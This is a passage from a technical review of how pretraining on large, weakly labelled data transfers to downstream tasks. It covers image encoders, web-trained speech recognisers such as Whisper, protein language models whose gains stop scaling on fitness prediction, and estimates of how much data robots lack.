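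Dropping the labels turned out to help with tasks that depend on position. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about the same size on Instagram pictures, as Mahajan's team had, but without the hashtags. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports a pool of about 17 billion images, from which the DINOv3 team selected 1.7 billion. In earlier models of this type, the features of small patches had grown worse during long training even as recognition of whole images improved. Siméoni and colleagues countered this by keeping the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the model.

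With its pretrained network frozen, DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO detection and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel in a scene. It beat specialised systems with fine-tuned image networks on both. On tasks that require judging the image as a whole, it was only comparable to models descended from CLIP.

The strongest image networks for answering questions now combine training on captions with training on pictures alone. SigLIP 2 does both, and *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits its picture-only training, which uses methods like DINO's, with making it better at locating things. In October 2026, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked image networks by how well a language model could answer questions with them. Versions of SigLIP 2 took the first six places, with a top average of 55.0, while the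 original CLIP came 25th with 49.8. Captions also help with search, since image features that do not line up directly with language are less useful for it, according to *Xray-Visual Models* (2026).

On this evidence, most of the general features come from the variety of the pictures. From captions, a network learns names and also learns to represent the distinctions that people write about. Training on hashtags that name a whole picture makes a network less sensitive to position, which is why the label-free models do so well where position matters.

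### What a recognising model knows

Results on images support the claim that pretraining saves task data, within limits. The advantage of ImageNet pretraining had vanished by 10,000 images on COCO and had shrunk to 0.1 points by 100,000 eye photographs. These limits depend on the pretraining, since Instagram pretraining still added more than five points on ImageNet with all 1.28 million labelled images available for fine-tuning. The gain grows logarithmically with the number of pretraining images, and faster if the networks grow too. Choosing better pictures can help more than using about 77 times as many.

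CLIP offers one good sign that the models have learned something general, though this is harder to establish. Ordinary ImageNet models lose a lot of accuracy when the same objects appear in other settings, such as sketches or video frames. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75 per cent of that gap. When Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier on CLIP's features to ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven collections of images from other settings fell slightly. The model's ability to recognise objects in many settings came from its broad training, since the fitting mostly taught it how they look in ImageNet.

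Zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car, tasks that most people find easy. Image-only training helps with judging distance. In Fan's depth tests, which used simple predictors on frozen features, the error was 0.38 for Web-DINO and 0.54 for SigLIP 2. These models therefore represent something of how a scene is arranged, but a world model must also represent how the scene changes. None of the training methods here rewards a network for predicting what happens next, because a photograph shows only one moment. A model can name a mug, outline it and estimate how far it is from the table's edge without having learned that a nudge would knock it to the floor.

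## Speech recordings with transcripts from the web

Unlike a photograph, a sound recording unfolds over time, but the transcript that usually accompanies it on the web contains only the words. People publish transcripts and subtitles for viewers, so for a speech recogniser they are weak labels, plentiful but often wrong. Researchers score a recogniser by its *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets one word wrong and omits another in a ten-word sentence scores 20 per cent. The character error rate is calculated the same way, using letters instead of words.

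### Finding and cleaning the transcripts

OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), was trained on about 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts. Roughly 438,000 hours were English speech with English text, 117,000 were transcribed speech in 96 other languages, and 125,000 were non-English speech with English translations. By comparison, a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours, and a project that merged seven of them reached 5,140.

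The team cut the audio into 30-second pieces and paired each piece with the words whose timestamps fell inside it. The network's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one word fragment at a time, like a language model that also receives the audio.

Older speech recognition software had written many of the transcripts, and its consistent errors, unlike scattered ones, do not cancel out in training. The team removed transcripts that showed signs of such software, such as text entirely in capitals or with no commas. They also used a program to identify the spoken language. If it didn't match the language of the text, they dropped the pair, unless the text was English, in which case they kept it as a translation example. After training a first model, they listed the sources on which it made the most errors and inspected the largest of these sources by hand. Many of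 the transcripts there covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it.

Some errors remained in the data. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh translation data was English audio that the language identification program had misclassified, and Whisper translated Welsh far worse than expected for that amount of data. Many transcripts also included speakers' names, which led early versions of the model to make up names. The team fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names.

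OpenAI never released the data, so outsiders could not measure how much the filtering mattered. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the process openly with 3 million hours of English audio. They trained Whisper's smallest design, with 39 million weights, on differently filtered versions and averaged the word error rate over 14 test sets. Checking only that speech and text were both in English left 2 million hours and gave an error rate of 37.2 per cent. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, another mark of machine captions, left 1.2 million hours and lowered the error rate to 22.7 per cent. A different filter, which kept only transcripts that roughly matched a machine's version of the same audio, left 0.9 million hours and gave an error rate of 20.7 per cent, 44 per cent lower than with the English check alone.

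Filtering can also be too strict. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, trained a model on 90,000 hours of Japanese web speech, then used it to transcribe the same recordings and compared the results with the original captions. One caption included the start of a sentence that was cut off in the audio. They continued training on only the clips where the two versions were close. The best cut-off was a character error rate of 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the test, and training on the clips below it removed up to 6.4 per cent of the model's remaining errors. Keeping only the clips below 10 per cent helped much less, probably because it also removed difficult recordings with correct captions.

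### More hours of speech

To see how much the amount of data mattered, Radford and colleagues trained the same 769-million-weight network on random fractions of their collection. The hours below include all languages and the translation data, and the error rates are averages over test sets the model had not trained on.

| Hours of training data | English word error rate (%) | Word error rate across other languages (%) |
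|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

In English, the first fourfold increase in training data halved the error rate, while the last 12.5-fold increase lowered it by only one percentage point. Whisper may have had little room left to improve, since its error rate on 25 varied recordings was within about one percentage point of that of professional transcription services. The network may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data.

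Across languages, the word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in the hours of speech available, so it was proportional to the hours raised to the power −1/4. On this trend, a language with a 40 per cent error rate at 100 hours would need 1,600 hours to reach 20 per cent and 25,600 to reach 10. This is a correlation across languages, and some languages with their own scripts, such as Hebrew and Korean, did worse than the trend.

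Ngo and colleagues found that gains levelled off earlier. They trained a network with 74 million weights on between 50,000 and 1 million hours of filtered English, repeating the smaller sets so that every run processed the same total. Twenty times as many distinct hours lowered the error rate by only 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. They suspect the network was too small.

These experiments vary the data for the final task. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a family of models for more than 1,600 languages, comes closer to testing whether more pretraining helps when the task data stays the same. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. They used wav2vec 2.0, which hides stretches of sound and trains the network to pick out the hidden sound from 101 candidates. They then used the same transcribed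 speech to fine-tune these networks and older ones, which had been pretrained in the same way on about a tenth of the hours.

On FLEURS, a test of read sentences in 102 languages, an older network with about 300 million weights, pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech, had a character error rate of 14.6 per cent. The new network of the same size had a rate of 12.0 per cent. At about a billion weights, the rate was 10.2 per cent for the older network and 8.9 per cent for the new one. Using ten times the pretraining data, from many more languages, therefore reduced errors by 13 to 18 per cent. However, the older small network was slightly better on a test of eight well-documented languages. Enlarging the new network to seven billion weights, with no extra data, cut its FLEURS error rate to 7.5 per cent.

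### Losing on the benchmark and winning elsewhere

For years the standard test of English speech recognition was LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings with 960 hours for training. By 2022 the best specialised system had a word error rate of 1.4 per cent on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. Whisper, which was not trained on LibriSpeech, had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, which specialised systems had reached years earlier.

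Radford and colleagues then took a specialised model that also scored exactly 2.7, a wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and tested both on other collections:

| Test recordings | Specialised on LibriSpeech (%) | Whisper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Telephone conversations (CallHome) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
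| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of 13 collections other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

A model can do well on a test drawn from the same source as its training data by recognising speech in general or by exploiting features of that source, such as bookish sentences, careful readers and good microphones. The LibriSpeech score reflects both. Neither model had trained on the other collections, where patterns learned from audiobooks were of little use, so the gap between the models there mostly reflects general ability. Radford and colleagues point out that people usually take such tests without having practised on the same source. Specialised models that match a person on LibriSpeech make about twice as many errors as that person elsewhere. The CallHome row is a better guide than the LibriSpeech score for a shop that wants its voicemail transcribed.

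Besides being trained on different data, Whisper is larger than the other model, and its decoder may supply some of the robustness by favouring plausible word sequences. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest Whisper, with 39 million weights and a 6.7 per cent error rate on LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech specialist on the other collections. The scoring may also have favoured Whisper slightly. Before counting errors, the team standardised spellings and contractions with rules they had developed alongside the model. Their rules gave Whisper a larger advantage than independently written rules did on three collections, including CallHome, but made little difference on most.

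Ngo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, training the same network design, with 244 million weights, on either filtered web speech or a mixture of academic datasets for the same total number of hours. The web-trained networks made fewer errors on the two collections that the academic mixture did not contain. Across all 14 short-recording tests, the difference shrank to 0.2 points in the longest runs, partly because the academic mixture included training recordings from some of those tests.

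The same problem affects Omnilingual ASR's lead over Whisper. On the 81 FLEURS languages that both support, its best model had a character error rate of 5.6 per cent, against 22.6 for Whisper large-v3. But its training data included FLEURS's training recordings. When Keren and colleagues trained a billion-weight model without them, the error rate on FLEURS rose from 12.0 to 21.0 per cent. A model trained only on readings of mostly religious texts in the same languages had an error rate of 35.7 per cent. The other sources therefore made the model much more robust to unfamiliar recordings, although they added more hours of speech as well as more variety.

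Fine-tuning on task data can still give specialised models the advantage. On VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection with roughly 100 hours of training data per language, the best fine-tuned system had a word error rate of 8.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for Whisper. On another multilingual test with only 10 hours per language, Whisper had the lower error rate, at 7.3 per cent compared with 9.7. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which by March 2026 compared 86 models on 12 datasets, starts from the observation that no model is best at everything and no single dataset is enough to judge a model.

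### How many hours a new language needs

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison with training from scratch. Zolkepli fine-tuned 24 pretrained models on 50 languages with little data, using at most 1,000 clips of each, or 82 hours in total. The best model reached a character error rate of 9.5 per cent but still got about a third of the words wrong. The same designs trained from random starting weights did at least 60 percentage points worse.

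The gap is this large partly because the baselines are big networks, and 82 hours is far too little to train one from scratch. A small network designed for scarce data would probably lose by less, as the small networks did on eye photographs. The result is still hard to explain without transfer, because on the 12 languages that none of the models officially supports, every model began with an error rate of at least 46 per cent and the best finished at 11.7 per cent.

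Most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from a small amount of data. With 25 clips per language, about three minutes of speech, one model's character error rate fell from 60.9 to 39.3 per cent. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) reports a character error rate of about 7 per cent for an indigenous Amazonian language after training on 0.54 hours of speech, but 37.5 per cent of the words were wrong. Omnilingual ASR can also use examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages they had left out of the transcribed training data. With ten examples, the character error rate was 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for their best model without examples. However, the unlabelled pretraining data probably included these languages.

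Good transcription usually takes longer. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on increasing amounts of speech. The table gives the lowest word error rate that any of the four reached at each amount:

| Language | 1 hour (%) | 10 hours (%) | 50 hours (%) | 100 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
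| Afrikaans | 22 | 10 | 2 | not tested |
| Lingala | 33 | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Akan | 46 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| Luganda | 56 | 48 | 30 | 25 |

The Afrikaans recordings are of people reading aloud, while the Akan ones are conversations, which are harder to transcribe. Luganda has long words, so a single wrong letter makes more of the text count as wrong, and its character error rates are much lower than its word error rates. The best model changed with the amount of data. Whisper was the worst of the four models on Luganda with one hour of data and the best by a wide margin with 100 hours.

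Nahabwe and colleagues trained no models from scratch, so their results cannot show how many hours pretraining saved. For a rough comparison, a Whisper model trained from random weights on 3,405 hours of speech, perhaps 2,200 of them English, had an English word error rate of 30.5 per cent. Pretrained models reached about 30 per cent on Akan and Luganda with 50 hours. The languages and recordings differ too much for an exact ratio, but pretraining probably reduced the hours needed at least tenfold.

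The pretraining data has to be relevant to the target language. *Efficient ASR for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on 3,000 hours of unlabelled speech chosen for its target languages beat a similarly sized model pretrained on 65,000 hours of English. Even a language close to a well-documented one can still need a lot of training data. *WARDEN* (2026), which describes a system for an endangered language with six hours of recordings, cites work in which Whisper needed more than 900 hours of Swiss German to bring its word error rate from 45 to 18 per cent.

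In Zolkepli's study, fine-tuning also raised the typical model's character error rate on English, Spanish, French and German by 5.7 points. A model that had first learned 40 of the 50 languages learned the other ten no faster, so a few dozen extra hours of speech in other languages did not substitute for the original large-scale pretraining.

Transcripts seem to matter most in pretraining when the network is small, much as captions did for images. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 11 languages separately, using 6.5 to 9.9 hours of speech for each. At 300 million weights, networks that had first learned to transcribe many languages beat those pretrained only on unlabelled speech in ten of the 11. At three billion weights, the networks pretrained without transcripts did better in all 11, though they had six times as many training steps. Their character error rates ranged from 1.5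 to 29 per cent, so some languages remained very difficult even with similar hours of speech and the same starting point.

### What a transcript requires

Whisper's pretraining task is almost identical to its final job, since captions already contain the words the model must write. Its success on unfamiliar recordings is therefore transfer between recordings that differ in accent, microphone and background noise. This is strong evidence that varied, imperfectly labelled data can make perception robust, but much weaker evidence that a model can apply what it has learned to a different kind of task.

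Transcription needs some knowledge beyond sounds. If a noisy recording could be either "the glass shattered" or "the glass scattered", a recogniser can choose "shattered" from knowing which words usually go together, without knowing anything about how glass breaks. The same ability causes some of Whisper's worst errors, when the decoder repeats a phrase in a loop or writes fluent text unrelated to the audio. For a robot, the nearest equivalent of Whisper's result would be a camera system that still recognises a glass in a dim, unfamiliar kitchen, which is a separate problem from picking the glass up.

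## Protein sequences: where larger pretraining stopped helping

Protein models are a harder test of transfer than Whisper because they are trained to fill gaps in sequences that biologists already have in full, which isn't useful in itself. Researchers want them for other tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape or which mutations will damage it.

### Learning from what evolution kept

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Each of the 20 kinds of amino acid has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of text, and public databases hold billions of these strings. A *protein language model* trains on them much as a language model trains on sentences. The usual method hides about 15 per cent of the letters and trains the model to predict them from the rest. The hidden letters serve as the weak labels, and the training data contains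 no description of what each protein does.

*ESM Cambrian*, an account of a model family from the biomedical non-profit Biohub, explains why this could teach a model some biology. Mutations arise at random, but organisms whose proteins stop working tend to die out, so the surviving sequences mostly work. If a position hardly varies among related proteins, the protein probably needs that amino acid there. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they often touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of the contact has to suit the other. Learning which parts touch therefore helps a model predict an amino acid at one end of a chain from those at the other.

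### Structure, where scale kept helping

The best-known success is ESM-2, a family of models from Meta. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022) trained versions with up to 15 billion weights. As the models grew, their internal representations contained more information about structure, until the team could predict the positions of individual atoms from a single sequence. Their method was up to 60 times faster than the best existing ones at similar accuracy. They used it to predict more than 617 million structures, over 225 million of them with high confidence.

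Biohub's newer family, ESM Cambrian or ESMC, continues the trend. In the test, a simple probe picks out pairs of amino acids in contact. For a chain of 200, the score is how many of the probe's 200 most confident pairs, excluding near neighbours in the chain, are actually in contact. Biohub found that this score rose in a straight line with training computation over several orders of magnitude, up to a model with six billion weights, and that it could predict the results of larger runs from small ones. Protein models therefore have a scaling law for structure as regular as those for text.

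### Ten tasks and three sizes of model

Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments on ten tasks to test whether the gain extended beyond structure to other things biologists want to know. They used two families of protein model, froze each network and trained a linear predictor on its features.

There were two kinds of control. One was a plain code for the amino acid at each position, with no network. The other was a network of the same design with random weights, either ordinary ones or, as in the studies of medical images, weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones. The table shows five of the tasks for CARP, one of the two families. The first row gives the share of correct answers. The others give a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ordering of the proteins matches the order from laboratory measurements and 0 if the two orders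 are unrelated. The last column shows how closely task scores followed pretraining performance across saved versions of the models, where 1 means that every improvement in pretraining came with a better score.

| Task | Plain code | Random weights, 640M | Pretrained, 38M | Pretrained, 76M | Pretrained, 640M | Link to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local structure (helix, strand or coil) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
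| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Viability of mutated viruses | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Antibody binding, weak mutants to strong | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Antibody binding, few mutations to many | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

The smallest of these pretrained models guessed 30 per cent of hidden amino acids correctly, and the largest guessed 38 per cent. Predictions of local structure also improved with each increase in model size. In the fourth task, researchers fit the predictor to mutants that bind worse than the original protein and then look for ones that bind better, which is close to what protein engineers do. Pretraining helped there, but the model with 17 times as many weights scored exactly the same as the small one.

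Only the three structure tests passed all of the team's checks for scaling. Five tasks gained from pretraining but did not keep gaining as pretraining improved, and on two the pretrained models did not reliably beat the controls. One of those two, shown in the last row of the table, had only 381 training examples.

Predictions of virus viability and melting temperature did improve with model size. But Li and colleagues found that on two of the three tasks where size helped, untrained networks in the other family, ESM, also improved as they grew, and by similar proportions. Improvement with size can therefore come partly from having more features to choose from. On the tasks where larger models stopped helping, most of the gain came from the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than 30. These tasks still had room for improvement, since fully fine-tuned models usually did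 better. The team acknowledges that its threshold for "scaling" was arbitrary, and the study tested only models that learn by filling gaps.

### Fine-tuning and small datasets

Fine-tuning might bring out abilities in a large model that a linear predictor on its frozen features misses. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested this with *mutation scans*, in which a laboratory makes many altered versions of one protein and measures how well each works. They fine-tuned five sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on 31 scans. Fine-tuning beat frozen features throughout, but the gain from size levelled off at around 650 million weights, and the 3-billion version was sometimes slightly worse.

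Using frozen features made it possible to test models with up to 15 billion weights. Larger models were slightly better on average, but the 150-million-weight ESM-2 slightly beat the 3-billion one on the mutation scans. Every ESMC model, including the smallest with 300 million weights, beat the 15-billion ESM-2. The 6-billion ESMC was only a little better than the 600-million one, although the same increase in size had clearly improved contact prediction.

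Vieira and colleagues think the size of the task data is part of the reason. The largest model describes each protein with far more numbers than the others do, and in their three test cases a predictor could not make full use of them with fewer than about 10,000 measurements. Many laboratories have far fewer. Because this limit comes from the size of the dataset, it leaves open whether the largest model captures more about proteins than the smaller ones.

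### Ranking mutations with no task data

A protein model can also score mutations zero-shot. The usual score compares the probability it gives the new amino acid with the probability it gives the original one:

score = log (P_new / P_original)

If the original has a probability of 0.5 and the replacement 0.05, the score is −2.3, which suggests a harmful change. A replacement with a probability of 0.25 scores −0.7, which suggests a milder effect. The method uses no laboratory measurements and assumes that a sequence works if the model gives it a high probability.

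Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, checked such scores against 154 mutation scans covering about 487,000 single mutations. Each larger ESM-2 model predicted natural sequences better, but the models' ranking of mutations improved only up to 650 million weights and got worse at 3 billion and 15 billion.

Their example of PTEN, a heavily studied human protein, shows how that happens. About a fifth of its mutations are clearly harmful and most of the rest are fairly harmless. The smallest model, with 8 million weights, made low-confidence predictions at nearly every position, so most mutations scored near zero. The 15-billion-weight model gave nearly every original amino acid a probability close to 1. If the original has 0.99, the 19 alternatives share the remaining 0.01 and score about −7.5 on average, so almost any mutation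 looks very harmful. The 150-million-weight model separated the harmful mutations from the fairly harmless ones, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the measured effect on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest and largest models.

Across all 154 scans, accuracy was highest where a model typically gave the original amino acids a probability of about 0.3. For proteins in that range, ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well. The largest models are less accurate because they give the original amino acids too high a probability in too many proteins.

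### Why a better predictor can do a worse job

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that pretraining teaches a model what evolution preserved, which may not be what a laboratory measures. Structure affects which positions in a sequence change together, but evolution may never have selected for binding to a particular antibody at a particular strength. In terms of the theory of shared features, pretraining would then not cover the features the task depends on.

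*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) provides some evidence that these models learn what evolution selects for. It compared 14 models of one design, AMPLIFY, each trained on a different yearly snapshot of a public database from 2011 to 2024. Scores on experiments that measure an organism's survival or growth improved most consistently as the snapshots got newer, while scores for other properties were flatter or more erratic.

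Biologists have also sequenced some species and protein families far more than others, and Spinner and colleagues show that new database entries increasingly resemble old ones. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, a summary of research on this problem, reports that a protein's species explained between 26 and 69 per cent of the variation in the likelihood models assigned to it, after accounting for protein type. A mutation could therefore score well because it makes a protein look more like one from a heavily sequenced species. *Protein Language Models*, the paper that introduced AMPLIFY, argues more generally that scaling helps only if the databases accurately represent which proteins work.

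More sequences did not steadily improve the AMPLIFY scores, which fell between 2018 and 2021 although the database gained about a billion sequences. Spinner and colleagues interpret the fluctuation as a sign that the data has not reached saturation. That seems generous, since the added sequences could also have been of little use for the task. Some of the fluctuation may also be chance, as there was only one training run for each year. Hou and colleagues found that five models differing only in their random starting points gave noticeably different probabilities for about a tenth of proteins.

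Large models may also memorise particular sequences instead of learning what a family has in common. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that gap-filling models overfit when they see the usual database repeatedly. They added sequences from environmental samples to avoid this. Hou and colleagues tested the idea by comparing ESM-2 with EVE, a model trained separately on the relatives of each protein. The 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 model's rank correlation with laboratory measurements averaged 0.47 where its confidence followed the pattern among the relatives, and 0.23 where it did not.

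Viral proteins are an exception, in that larger models still do better on them. These proteins are scarce in the databases, so even large models are not very confident about them. This fits the confidence explanation and is hard to reconcile with the view that size is harmful in itself.

Simple methods were also hard to beat. Counting how often each amino acid occurs at each position among a protein's relatives gave an average correlation of 0.36 over the same mutations. RITA, a general protein language model, scored 0.37, and EVE scored 0.41.

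### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Groups that build large models have answered that critics are testing the models on the wrong things, or before giving them any laboratory data. Profluent, a company that designs proteins, trained ProGen3 models with up to 46 billion weights on 3.4 billion proteins. Its *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) reports that the largest model generated 59 per cent more distinct proteins than one with 3 billion weights, and 198 per cent more than one with 339 million. In the laboratory, cells typically produced these proteins about as well as natural ones from the same families.

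Profluent then fine-tuned the models on a limited amount of laboratory data. The largest model's correlation with measured fitness rose from 0.331 to 0.673, and larger models gained more from this than smaller ones. The starting figure is no better than one would expect from counting amino acids, although the test sets may differ. The ProGen3 result is therefore consistent with the critics' view of pretraining alone, but conflicts with what Vieira's team reported after fine-tuning. The two studies used different kinds of model and different fine-tuning methods, and Vieira's largest fine-tuned model was far smaller than ProGen3's. Profluent also sells access to its models.

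Biohub (2026) makes the boldest claim. In May 2026 it announced "a world model of protein biology", built on an ESMC model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Its researchers used ESMFold2, which turns the model's features into three-dimensional structures, to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs bound their targets, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those derived from antibodies. These are impressive results for new proteins that bear little resemblance to known ones. But designing a protein to fit a target depends largely on structure, where scale is already agreed to help, and the announcement includes no comparison with a smaller language model.

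Results on other properties are mixed. *ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger models generally scored highest on mutation effects and other laboratory tasks. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found no gain from size in predicting whether antibodies clump together, how well they bind or how they behave in the body, and only marginal gains for heat stability. Another approach is to supply the missing information directly. PoET-2, described in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025), reads a sample of a protein's relatives, and optionally its structure, before scoring a mutation. It set new records on zero-shot tests.

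A little laboratory data can substitute for a great deal of pretraining. For β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, the AMPLIFY models' zero-shot correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 as the database grew. A simple predictor fitted to one earlier experiment on the same enzyme reached about 0.6 with any of the models, including the one from 2011. Spinner and colleagues found that adding data from a second and third experiment raised the correlation above every zero-shot score. The experiments covered nearly identical sets of mutations, so this is an easier test than predicting the effects of unmeasured mutations.

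### Measuring the link

Falling pretraining error is therefore not enough to show that a model is getting better at a task. The scaling law that Hernandez's team fitted for Python offers limited reassurance, because the team measured how well models predicted code, which is the pretraining task applied to new material. The problem extends beyond proteins. Spinner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance scaled predictably on only 39 per cent of 46 tasks.

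The relationship has to be measured for each kind of task, including robotics, where a model that predicts recorded movements better may not complete more jobs. As the protein studies suggest, researchers can save versions of a model during pretraining, fit each to the same task data and see whether the scores keep rising, with untrained networks of each size as a control. The test data should also be independent of the pretraining data. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* points out that pretraining sets now cover so many known proteins that independent test proteins are hard to find. The study had to divide the sequences into unrelated groups before pretraining began.

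## How much data robots have and where more could come from

Robot builders have to make their data before they can train on it, whereas biologists already had billions of protein sequences when they began training models on them. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder calls robot learning "science rich and data poor". The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text (Potter, *How to Train Your Robot*, 2026), and the largest language models train on tens of trillions. There is no comparable stock of recordings that pair what a robot's cameras saw with how the robot moved.

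### Counting in years

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. Goldberg (2025) wrote in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data behind a large vision-language model, which is trained on text and images together. The largest set of robot recordings then reported lasted about one year. He credits the conversion into years to a 2024 social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

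*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3, a 2024 language model from Meta, trained on about 14 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, that is 10.5 trillion words. Reading them nonstop at 200 words a minute would take 875 million hours, or just under 100,000 years. A company with 100,000 hours of recorded robot work has about 11 years of it, so the text would last nearly 9,000 times as long.

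The size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. If a robot has three cameras and the model takes ten images a second from each, at 256 tokens per image, an hour of recording is about 28 million tokens, while an hour of reading is 16,000. The 100,000 hours of recording then come to 2.8 trillion tokens, only a fifth as many as in Llama 3's text. The token count overstates the robot data, because most images are nearly the same as the one before. But reading time is no better a unit, because it measures how fast people read, not how much a model learns from a page.

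How much more data robots need also depends on the target. GPT-3, already a general model, learned from about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2,100 years of reading, which is about 190 times the 100,000 hours. A twenty-year-old can usually fold a shirt after only about 13 years awake, though some of that ability may come from evolution.

### Three estimates

Goldberg's one year is already out of date. Dyna Robotics, a start-up, said in July 2026 that it had more than 200,000 hours of pretraining data, or 23 years, although this may include video of people. The figure appears in 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, a Chinese report on a robotics forum in Shanghai. At the same forum Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, gave an estimate of the gap that is far larger than the one Levine had given ten months earlier:

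| Estimate | Robot data | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, August 2025 | Largest set of recordings then reported | Text and images behind a vision-language model | About 100,000-fold |
| Levine, September 2025 | Physical Intelligence's own data | Data sets for training on several media at once | 10- to 100-fold |
| Yao, July 2026 | Data for training robots today | Training data of leading language models | Over 10,000-fold |

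Much of the disagreement comes from what each of them counted. Goldberg compared durations. Levine told Patel that such comparisons are very hard, because consecutive moments of a robot's experience are so alike that a huge file may hold little information. He therefore chose multimodal data sets as the closest match. Yao said his ratio holds for both tokens and hours. For 100,000 hours of recordings, that would mean only about four tokens per second, so his count probably leaves out most of the video.

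Yao also named a target of about 100 million hours, or 11,400 years. He expects that much data to give robots that work out of the box, follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80 per cent of the time. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet fitted a scaling law that would support his number over one ten times larger or smaller. Yao runs Mifeng Technology, which sells data for training robots, so he has a commercial interest, as Levine does. When Patel asked Levine whether his goal needed 100 or 1,000 times more data, Levine said that nobody knows, but he thought it reasonable to guess that robots need as much experience as language models do.

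Recording 100 million hours of data by steering robots would take 10,000 people five years at 2,000 hours a year each. At an assumed $50 an hour for the operator and the robot, this would cost $5 billion. Levine told Heater that real-world data is "not actually that costly", and compared collecting it to building a house or a bridge. The comparison is fair, since $5 billion is enough to build a very large bridge. But the estimate assumes that every hour is usable, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of such recordings are useful for training.

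### Where recordings can come from

In *teleoperation*, a person steers a robot through a task while the system records camera images and the robot's joint positions. The model then learns to predict the next movement from the images and current positions. A person can also record a task without a robot by using a handheld gripper fitted with sensors, such as the common UMI device. *Egocentric video*, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, needs only a camera. The rankings below are rough, since few companies publish their costs.

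| Source | Cost | Variety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, as each hour needs a robot and an operator | Limited to places where companies put robots | Usually touch, and the operator's natural dexterity |
| Handheld grippers | Lower, with no robot to buy or move | Wide, since people can carry them anywhere | The robot's arm and motors, and force unless the gripper measures it |
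| Egocentric video | Low | Very wide | The robot's movements and the forces of contact |
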